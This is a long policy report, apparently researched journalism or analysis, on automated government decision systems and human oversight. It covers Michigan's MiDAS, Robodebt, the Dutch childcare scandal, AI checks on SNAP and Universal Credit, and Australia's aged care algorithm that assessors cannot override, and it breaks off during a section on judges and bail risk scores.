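| Full review, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In the full review, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. The agency says the total of 67,739 cases involved 49,910 people. The federal court's figure of 67,740 accused individuals nearly matches this total, so it is probably a count of cases rather than people. Only about 7% of the cases had gone through appeals, so appeals, the usual protection against wrong decisions, could have caught few of the errors.

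These percentages are error rates for accusations of fraud, and don't show that MiDAS was equally bad at finding overpayments. The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS may have been a reasonable tool for finding files that needed a second look, but it also replaced human judgement about intent, which its programming had no means of establishing.

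Investigators did not solve the problem. Their cases still had a 44% reversal rate, which is terrible for accusations of fraud. These cases may have differed from the others, so the table doesn't show how much the investigators helped. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers about half of the cases with some staff involvement, reports that the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of those it reversed. An investigator who trusted the averaged figures would have repeated the software's mistake.

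It was often unclear whether a person had decided a case. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same if-then rules as the software. An employee opened the file of a claimant named Hyon Pak, and the software closed it about four hours later. One employee later swore that she had decided the case, and another testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic, but its August 2017 figures imply a share of 64% among the findings it reviewed.

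MiDAS nevertheless looked successful while it was running. Fraud findings and the fund that received the penalties both rose immediately. Press accounts put the fund at about $3 million in 2011 and over $150 million in 2016. Each false accusation raised both figures until someone reversed it. The share of findings that held up under careful review would have shown that the system was failing badly, but Michigan did not have that number until after it had stopped the automatic findings.

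### Refunds, lawsuits and a replacement

The agency agreed in a February 2017 settlement to review the old findings, and by August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a new law also barred the agency from finding a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification. But refunds could not undo all the harm from the accusations. Carr describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt or still fail credit checks, and GovTech reports that some faced criminal charges.

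Compensation for this damage took much longer. The class action *Bauserman* began in 2015. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court limited the case to people who first had money taken on or after March 9, 2015, and in 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a court approved it in January 2024. About 3,000 people qualified, so the average payment was less than $7,000 before any legal fees.

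Claimants fared worse in the federal lawsuits over damages. The district court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures denied people due process, but it would not let the plaintiffs represent everyone else because the system had harmed people in different ways. Some never got a notice, some got a confusing one, and only some had their wages averaged. On appeal, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures used on them violated clearly established law.

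MiDAS kept running after 2015. During the pandemic its rules helped the agency close fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. In 2023 the agency hired Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS and its online portal (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). A new platform, MiUI, replaced the portal in November 2026. The agency's director expects MiUI to improve both fraud prevention and convenience, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*.

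### Why a system might turn towards punishment and stay there

Maxim Dedyaev uses MiDAS as a central example in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, published in July 2026. Dedyaev's theory is that welfare systems behave like a ratchet, which turns easily in one direction and resists turning back. The theory builds on the political scientist Paul Pierson's work on path dependence. Dedyaev distinguishes between supporting people and controlling them, and looks especially at who bears the burden of a false positive, a case the system wrongly flags. The claimant bore it in Michigan, whereas in a supportive system the state does, for instance by helping someone who would have managed without help.

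The study makes four propositions:

1. The same system can both support and control people. The balance depends on how institutions set it up, including the quality of appeals and who bears the cost of errors.
2. Systems move from support towards control more often than from control towards support.
3. They do so because control is easier to measure. An agency can put money recovered and violations detected into this year's budget request, whereas a crisis that never happened leaves nothing obvious to count.
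4. Moving back takes outside force, such as a lawsuit, a new law or a scandal, and costs far more than the original change.

Dedyaev tested these propositions on six American systems that dealt with unemployment fraud in Michigan and New York, health cover for poor people in Illinois, child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, support for young people leaving foster care in Washington state, and homelessness in Los Angeles County. Using 52 documents, Dedyaev rated each system at two or three points in time on the same six features, including human oversight, appeals and the figures the agency used to show success.

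A case in New York supports the claim about measurement. The state's labour department publicly took credit for preventing more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked for evidence. Dedyaev also found limits to the claim in Illinois, where the system assigns people to health plans rather than punishing them, and officials did not rely mainly on punitive figures. Los Angeles and Washington show that governments can measure prevented harm if they set out to.

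Michigan's unemployment agency stopped MiDAS's automatic fraud findings after 22 months, by its own administrative decision, though a lawsuit was pending. Dedyaev writes that MiDAS took one administrative decision to start and nine years to reverse. The nine-year figure is accurate for compensation, since most of that time went on establishing what the state owed the system's victims, but automatic findings ended much sooner. Starting MiDAS also took more than a single decision, because it required contracts, design work and $47 million. Reversal was still slow and costly, but the difference between starting the system and reversing it was smaller than Dedyaev's comparison suggests.

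MiDAS is also a poor example of drift. Dedyaev describes a system that promised support and then turned to control, but the contractor wanted more fraud findings before the software existed, and the automatic findings began as soon as MiDAS went live. Michigan seems to have chosen control at the start and then had trouble getting rid of it.

Dedyaev strengthened the method by specifying in advance what evidence would count against each proposition and by including Los Angeles, where drift seemed likely but did not occur. But Dedyaev picked each case because it showed a particular part of the mechanism, so we can't use the sample to estimate how often systems drift. Only MiDAS went through a forced reversal from start to finish, so the fourth proposition depends heavily on one case. Poland's job-centre profiling, which the government scrapped after a referral to the Constitutional Court, also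 fits that proposition. Dedyaev acknowledges a bias towards public scandals, which leave more documents than quiet corrections by sensible managers would.

One person rated all the systems, so there is no check on whether someone else would have rated them the same way. The study uses the two unemployment systems to argue that crises only speed up the ratchet, but it attributes both to the pandemic despite dating MiDAS to 2013, which undermines the argument. The theory is plausible and the case histories are useful, but six cases rated by one researcher do not establish a general law.

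### Los Angeles: letting the state pay for mistakes

Los Angeles County has used a predictive model since 2021 to find people at high risk of becoming homeless, so that staff can offer them help. The model draws on records from several public agencies, much as a fraud detection system might. If it wrongly flags someone, the county may spend money on a person who would have kept their home anyway, but that person doesn't lose a benefit or have to prove their innocence.

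Dedyaev found that the programme did not move towards control over four years, despite heavy political pressure. California had spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising. Dedyaev credits several features of the programme. It cannot impose penalties, people use the model's output as a starting point for their own decisions, no law ties entitlements to that output, and outside researchers continuously evaluate the programme. Early assessments suggest that it substantially reduces homelessness, but the results of the main experiment have not been published.

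The comparison with Michigan is less straightforward than Dedyaev suggests. The study calls the two systems broadly the same type, but MiDAS applied fixed rules to discover past fraud, while the Los Angeles model estimates future risk. A programme that only offers help is also unlikely to start punishing people, whatever its software. Also, if the model misses a family that is about to lose its home, the family bears the consequences rather than the county, and each unnecessary grant leaves less of a limited budget for such families.

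The principle is still useful. A benefit agency could keep paying a claimant until a person has looked at the evidence and any appeal is over. The state would lose some money to fraudsters, but it would also have a financial reason to make accurate accusations and review them quickly.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on nearly the same arithmetic as MiDAS. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Staff had previously checked differences with employers, but now recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that it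 could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. Refunds and a class action settlement followed, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The government still matches benefit records with tax data, and has since automated other decisions, including assessments for aged care.

The Dutch scandal combined software with a harsh repayment rule. Parents who could not document part of their childcare costs, or had not paid their full share, often had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A self-learning model chose which applications staff should check, and for years it raised the risk scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Staff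 reviewed the flagged files without knowing why the model had picked them. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Compensation has taken years, and the childcare benefit still exists. Better software would not have prevented most of this, because officials and judges were enforcing the repayment rule themselves.

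### Food stamps: buying AI to avoid a penalty

American states now have a strong financial reason to automate checks on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), or food stamps, which helps poor households buy food. States decide who gets the benefits, but the federal government has always paid for them. A 2025 law will make states with high error rates pay part of the cost. According to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026), states with a payment error rate of 6% to 8% will have to pay 5% of benefit costs from October 2027. The share rises to 10% for error rates between 8% and 10%, and to 15% above that.

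A small reduction in a state's error rate can therefore save it a lot of money. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe $100 million with an error rate of 8.1%, but $50 million with a rate of 7.9%. The national rate was 10.62% in 2025, and only nine states were below 6%. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) estimates that states would owe about $9 billion in total at those rates. Reason supports the penalties because states have had little incentive to be careful with federal money. This argument has merit, since the rate was 3.2% in 2013 and states have responded to the law with more training, quality checks and new technology.

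*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, November 2026) describes purchases in four states. Nevada has spent about $1 million on SAS software that scores cases by their risk of error, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that Florida had an error rate of 12.97% and could face a bill of $1 billion. Given the size of that bill, the software would be worth its price even if it had only a small chance of working.

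Michigan is also using AI again, with a tool called MiCARA that looks for mistakes and inconsistencies before staff approve a case. Officials told state senators in March that the tool had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, which they called a massive improvement. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the $150,000 came from about 1,500 of the reviews, or roughly $100 each. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, has requested records about the tool and cites MiDAS as a reason for concern.

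Unlike MiDAS, MiCARA checks cases before payment, does not accuse anyone of fraud, and leaves the decision to a caseworker. SNAP errors also include underpayments, so a good tool could get some families more money. Nevada says its system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. SAS reports that Nevada's system helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months, enough to cover the purchase price within a year.

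A state can lower its payment error rate by refusing eligible households, because the rate leaves out wrongful denials. The federal government measures those separately, but the new penalty does not depend on them. Suppose 50 households apply with confusing paperwork, and 40 of them qualify. If the state approves all 50, it makes 10 wrong payments that count against it. If it refuses all 50, it avoids those errors, but 40 eligible households go without help. A caseworker under pressure to lower the rate may therefore treat a flag as a reason to refuse or delay, even if the software only recommends another look. States could guard against this by publishing wrongful denials and processing times next to the payment error rate, and by checking flagged and unflagged cases separately.

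### Britain's test on Universal Credit

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, was testing a machine learning model to select Universal Credit claims for checks. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. The department says that the model only helps to choose cases and that staff will always decide whether a payment should change. It also says that its existing case reviews have saved £1.7 billion, which is evidence for reviewing claims but doesn't show that this model should choose them.

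The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. On that figure, about 79 of every 100 people reviewed go through a stressful process although their payments are correct. Better selection by the model would spare some of them, which could be an argument for using it. But the group also says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. A model could raise the overall share of reviews that find an error and still send far too many honest people from one of these groups for review.

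Claimants will find it hard to challenge their selection, because the department keeps some of the model's criteria secret to stop fraudsters from avoiding them. That concern is reasonable, but the department could still publish results. It could review a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects, then report how often each method finds an error and how many people with correct payments it sends for review, broken down by age, disability and nationality. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, says it will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected.

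## Aged care in Australia: an assessment algorithm that assessors cannot override

In Australia, a trained assessor interviews each older person who applies for help at home and records the answers. Algorithms then set the applicant's funding and place in the queue. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have been unable to change either result, even one that looks clinically wrong. Britain's benefits department, by contrast, promises that staff will always decide whether a Universal Credit payment should change.

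The Support at Home programme pays for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and gardening so that people can stay out of residential care. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

### From an interview to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a structured digital assessment of a person's physical, cognitive and social needs. Officials told a Senate hearing that assessments can take up to three hours and that assessors do about 24% of them by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for mobility or memory. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person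 waits.

The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, health policy researcher Hal Swerissen writes in the Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

The funding algorithm works in three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first identifies what the person being assessed can do. The second accounts for how well their needs are being met, for instance by a relative who cooks for them. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of someone otherwise similar. This layer consists of regression equations, formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of past cases.

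The department insists that the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not machine learning, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. That is a fair description of how it runs, since the same answers always produce the same level. But the formula still depends on data from more than 22,000 trial assessments.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If an assessor writes that a man has barely eaten since his wife died, the note can shape his support plan, but the problem will affect his funding only if one of the fixed questions captures it. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told senators that feeding the notes into the algorithm was "not practical". Language models have made it more practical, although using one would make the result harder to explain or reproduce.

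A human still formally decides the classification, but this official, called an assessment delegate, must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Atkinson said the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said, and to confirm that it accurately represents the person. Dutch grant officers in the early 1980s had slightly more power, because they could reject the computer's proposal.

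Assessors keep some judgement. They help write the support plan, and they may depart from the algorithm's result to recommend residential care, end-of-life care or a short recovery programme. An assessor can therefore recommend a nursing home for someone when the algorithm has recommended home support, but cannot raise the same person's home support from level 3 to level 4.

### How the override disappeared

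Development of the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors. A national trial from April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments in three months. Atkinson told the Senate that assessors had been able to override the tool during the trial period.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data from the national trial. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would work alongside human funding assessments. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. It wrote that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope".

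Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the tests for incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of cases, or at most about 660 people for each test. They rarely did the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Most people probably didn't need the incontinence and depression tests, but the department had few cases to use in estimating how much those problems add to a person's needs.

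The government removed the override while preparing the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, the department's head of home support, told senators that the decision was "made by government" through the normal budget process. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told a newspaper that "the worst thing the government did was to disallow assessors to override it." Senator Paul Scarr read the interview out in Parliament (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*).

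In September 2025, two months before the launch, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a general warning titled *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025). It followed one man's complaint and urged agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. By mid-October, health officials were emailing each other about how to explain the limits on overriding the IAT. On 31 October, the day before the system took effect, they planned to send assessors an updated manual that restricted overrides to the few situations described above.

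The department's prepared questions and answers included a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the right result. The suggested answer cited the 22,000 assessments, assessors' skill in completing the questionnaire, and future monitoring, none of which was evidence that the results were correct. The department also planned to monitor how often assessors used the override and to raise any improper use with their employers.

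A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that released emails show officials warning the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm. The policy probably did not originate with any such warning, since the government had settled it in a budget more than a year earlier.

There is little sign that anyone tested the final arrangement as a whole. The Ombudsman later found that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department replied that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The department could use those assessments to estimate how many people a new formula would put at each level, but not to learn what would happen once assessors could no longer correct its results, because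 the ban on overrides had not yet begun.

### Consistency, and what it depends on

The government's main argument is fairness between applicants. Pugh told the Senate that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest of the old levels, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. He said that some people had also received more than they needed and that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up. The department presents standardisation as a way to share limited aged care funding equitably.

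The gap between jurisdictions is good evidence of a problem. Some places may have frailer applicants, but only a big difference in health would explain 60% against 20–25%. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave funds unspent when they can't find a care worker. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from the small Centre Alliance party, said the government also underspent on the new programme, by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year.

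It is less clear how much consistency the algorithm has achieved. It treats two people alike if their recorded answers match, but assessors still choose those answers. The department has blamed assessors' data entry for wrong results, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If that is right, the same person could still get different funding from different assessors. Assessors who disagree with a result may also learn which answers would have produced a different one, much as lenders' staff learned to turn a "caution" from Loan Prospector into an "accept".

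The government also lacks the strongest argument for automation in other fields, which is a comparison with human judgement based on outcomes. Freddie Mac could compare its software with human underwriters because it later learned which borrowers had fallen behind. Swerissen says the equivalent in aged care would be to check whether people with a given assessment did well on the care they received, and that there is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support people with particular answers would need. A formula built on those estimates may be more consistent than any one expert, but its agreement with the experts can't show that it is more accurate than they are.

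Swerissen also warns that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines the tests. Errors in different tests can instead partly cancel out, but nobody can tell whether they do without a check against outcomes.

### Reviews, complaints and queues

Pugh told senators that by early June 2026 the system had produced 212,549 assessments and 0.5% of applicants had asked for a review (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*). That is about 1,060 people. Months earlier, when the department had received about 800 requests, it had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. If reviewers changed 13% of all 1,060 decisions, about 140 people would get a different result, fewer than one in a thousand of those assessed.

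This figure is not the algorithm's error rate, because applicants have only 28 days to ask for a review and often don't know why they got their level. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules as delegates, in which case they can correct a wrong answer but not a bad formula. Pugh said assessors' most common complaint was less about the results than about being unable to change them, but assessors who were happy with the results would have little reason to change them.

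Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). The Older Persons Advocacy Network reports hundreds of complaints. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) claims that the algorithm consistently underassesses people's needs. Complaints can't establish whether this is true, because people who get too much funding rarely complain. Providers also have a financial reason to report low assessments, since they earn more when their clients have larger packages.

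In April the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers that the tool "insufficiently captures frailty", which it called the leading predictor of hospital admission and death among older Australians. It also said the tool gives too little weight to poor sight and hearing, misses early signs of malnutrition and does not screen properly for elder abuse. If the society is right, the errors would mainly affect particular groups of patients, and the average result could still look reasonable.

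The government has already made an exception for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, takes this as proof that the algorithm doesn't work, though a tool can work for most applicants and still fail a small group. But an exception for one diagnosis helps only people whose problem officials have already noticed. If assessors could override the algorithm, they could help the first patient with an unusual condition without waiting for enough complaints to justify a new exception.

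The queues for care existed before the algorithm became binding. In October 2025, more than 200,000 people were waiting for either a package or an assessment, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 9*. About 113,150 of those awaiting assessment that month faced an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. At the end of June 2026, over 106,000 people were still waiting for the level of help they had been approved for. More than 6,400 people had died while waiting, according to figures from earlier in the year.

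The shortage of packages came before the priority algorithm, and some very old people will die during any wait, so those deaths do not measure the algorithm's mistakes. But while packages are scarce, the algorithm helps decide who waits longest. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) blames flaws in the assessment tool, along with long waits and rising costs to users, for "accelerating decline" in people the programme should be keeping at home.

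### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), which called human oversight, transparency and review essential. In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

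Anderson found that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithms' decisions, and that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, he found that public statements gave the impression that past trials had covered the current model. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, and had made too little use of complaints to find faults.

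Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how it turned answers into results. A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because a formula is far easier to check than a neural network if you have the equations, but the rules left out the equations in the third layer. The department published more information on 6 October, shortly before Anderson's report. He welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce an assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

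Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The first was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a way to seek review and publish the algorithms behind them. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. Australia's planned federal framework on automated decisions could provide this oversight.

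The most important of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that a delegate can substitute a different decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also recommended a full review of the assessment laws and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, clearer explanations of how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

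Anderson considered many of the algorithm's outcomes inappropriate, but he did not test whether its results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The case for an override holds even if errors are rare. If the algorithm were right for 99% of applicants, more than 2,000 of the 212,549 assessments by June would still have been wrong, and the assessors who noticed could not have corrected the results.

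### Attempts to bring the override back

In early June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities. The review did not cover human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). The department let delegates who spotted an error return a completed assessment to the assessor, but only once per assessment.

The opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock then jointly sponsored a bill to restore the override. The Senate passed it on 2 July, with only the governing Labor party voting against. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised a different solution that morning, in which a delegate could refer a case to the department's secretary, its most senior official, who could then use discretion. In October the government announced a review route for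 exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

The available and proposed remedies would give different people the power to correct a result:

| Remedy | Who can act | What they can change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned assessment | Delegate, then assessor | Errors in the recorded answers | Announced in June |
| Internal review | Department's reviewers | The funding decision, if the applicant asks within 28 days | Available |
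| Exceptional-circumstances route | Department, after a referral | Results for a limited group of complex cases | Expected in January 2027 |
| Senate bill | Assessor | Funding or priority, if the tool has understated a person's needs | Passed by the Senate, not by the House |

Anderson doubts that referral to the department is enough. The value of referral will depend mainly on how many cases delegates are allowed to refer and how quickly officials answer. The system handled about 30,000 assessments a month in its first seven months, so if delegates referred 1% of them, the department would have 300 cases a month to decide. Officials would decide those cases without having met the applicants, all of whom the assessors would have interviewed.

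In late November a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. It called for the law to be changed immediately to let assessors override the algorithm at the point of assessment. Senators also said a recently introduced priority mechanism for people with complex needs was too inflexible, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. The government has not adopted the override, and to become law the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

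### Why restoring it is slow

The law is the most obvious obstacle. The department says section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level so closely that a delegate cannot approve a different level. Scarr, who sits on the Senate committee that examines such rules, pointed out that the section never mentions overrides and that nobody had told the committee about guidelines forbidding them. Both can be right, because a rule that fixes the criteria for every level prevents overrides even if it doesn't mention them. Senators could therefore approve the rule without noticing that it had this effect.

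Money probably matters more. Rae said the Senate bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion", which Egan calls unsubstantiated. The bill would let assessors correct only results that understate someone's needs, so it would almost certainly increase spending, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with Rae's statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Egan's report gives no period for the cost. If it were spread over four years, A$6 billion would be A$1.5 billion a year, enough to move 75,000 to 280,000 people up one level, depending on their starting level.

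The two statements make sense together only if assessors would raise the funding of many people whom the tool had classified correctly. The government may well expect this, given how many top-level packages some jurisdictions approved under the old system. It could test this by allowing overrides in one region, requiring written reasons and having independent clinicians review a sample. If assessors proved too generous, the department could limit or audit their overrides instead of banning them everywhere.

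Staffing is also a constraint. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments. It would need to verify assessors' qualifications before giving them more power over public money. The bill would also let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new, backdated assessment. Rae said the bill would add about five months to waiting times. If reassessments caused the whole delay, there would be about 150,000 of them at the present pace, equal to roughly 70% of everyone assessed by June. That seems high, but even a much smaller number would delay people still waiting for their first assessment.

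The software should be easier to change because it already has an override function for residential and short-term care, which prompts the assessor for a reason. The department would still have to change where the function applies, update its manuals and retrain staff. Most experienced assessors used their own judgement on funding until October 2025, so they can probably still do it. That advantage will fade as they leave and the department replaces them with people who have only ever had to accept the software's result.

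### The disability insurance bill

A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The phrase suggests decisions that require someone to weigh a person's circumstances as well as apply a fixed test. The bill would go further than the government did in aged care, where it turned the funding decision into a calculation by writing criteria into the rules.

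Healthed sees the disability reforms as a closer parallel to the aged care tool than Robodebt, because Robodebt sent debt notices without anyone meeting the recipients. Both the aged care and disability systems turn a person's condition into scores, and the weights in the disability system are not public.

The disability bill met widespread opposition in hearings and thousands of submissions to a Senate inquiry, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026). By 1 July, the inquiry had published an interim report but the bill had not yet passed. The site, which strongly opposes the bill, took the report as a sign that the government would push the bill through anyway. Disabled people could at least object before the change became law, whereas most older Australians learned that assessors had lost their override only after it happened.

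## What officials and judges do with algorithmic advice

The case for restoring the override in Australian aged care depends on assessors using it well. Experiments and court records show that people sometimes follow software's advice despite good evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias, and sometimes reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

### Three Dutch experiments

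The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no evidence of automation bias, though other writers often cite the experiments as proof of it.

In the first experiment, 605 participants assessed teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. There was no significant difference in how often the two groups followed the prediction. If people trusted machines too much, the first group should have followed it more often. A second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result.

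The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs about a group. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Either kind of advice could give people a respectable reason to act on a prejudice they already had.

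The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They too followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the expert, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, shortly before the experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because all the participants had lived through the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the general public in training, or take more care over how their answers look in a survey about ethnicity.

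The results on automation bias suggest that participants trusted an algorithm no more than an expert. They don't show that participants resisted bad advice, because someone who gives in to both sources would also show no difference. A single hypothetical decision also lacks the pressures of a real office, such as a long queue, a manager who asks for reasons, or a hundred earlier cases in which the software was right.

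### Bail and the promise of better predictions

American bail hearings show how judges use algorithmic advice under real pressure. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set conditions, or require money, and defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. In many places the judge also receives a risk score but is free to ignore it. The score uses the defendant's record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again.

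Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated what a good algorithm could achieve if it decided which defendants to jail before trial. In their simulation, it could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures raised hopes for risk scores, but they are estimates for a system in which judges always follow the algorithm's recommendations.

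Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011, but judges often didn't follow the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations every time. That would have meant releasing all of these defendants, a large change for judges who had been jailing more than a third of them.

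The law initially changed how judges set bail. But *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which draws on more than a million Kentucky cases, found that the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. Kentucky therefore did not get the improvement without drawbacks that the later simulation predicted, and judges may have had reasons for their caution beyond stubbornness.

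### Judges who override a risk score

Whether judges should override a score depends on how well they choose which scores to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based tool rated each defendant from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention.

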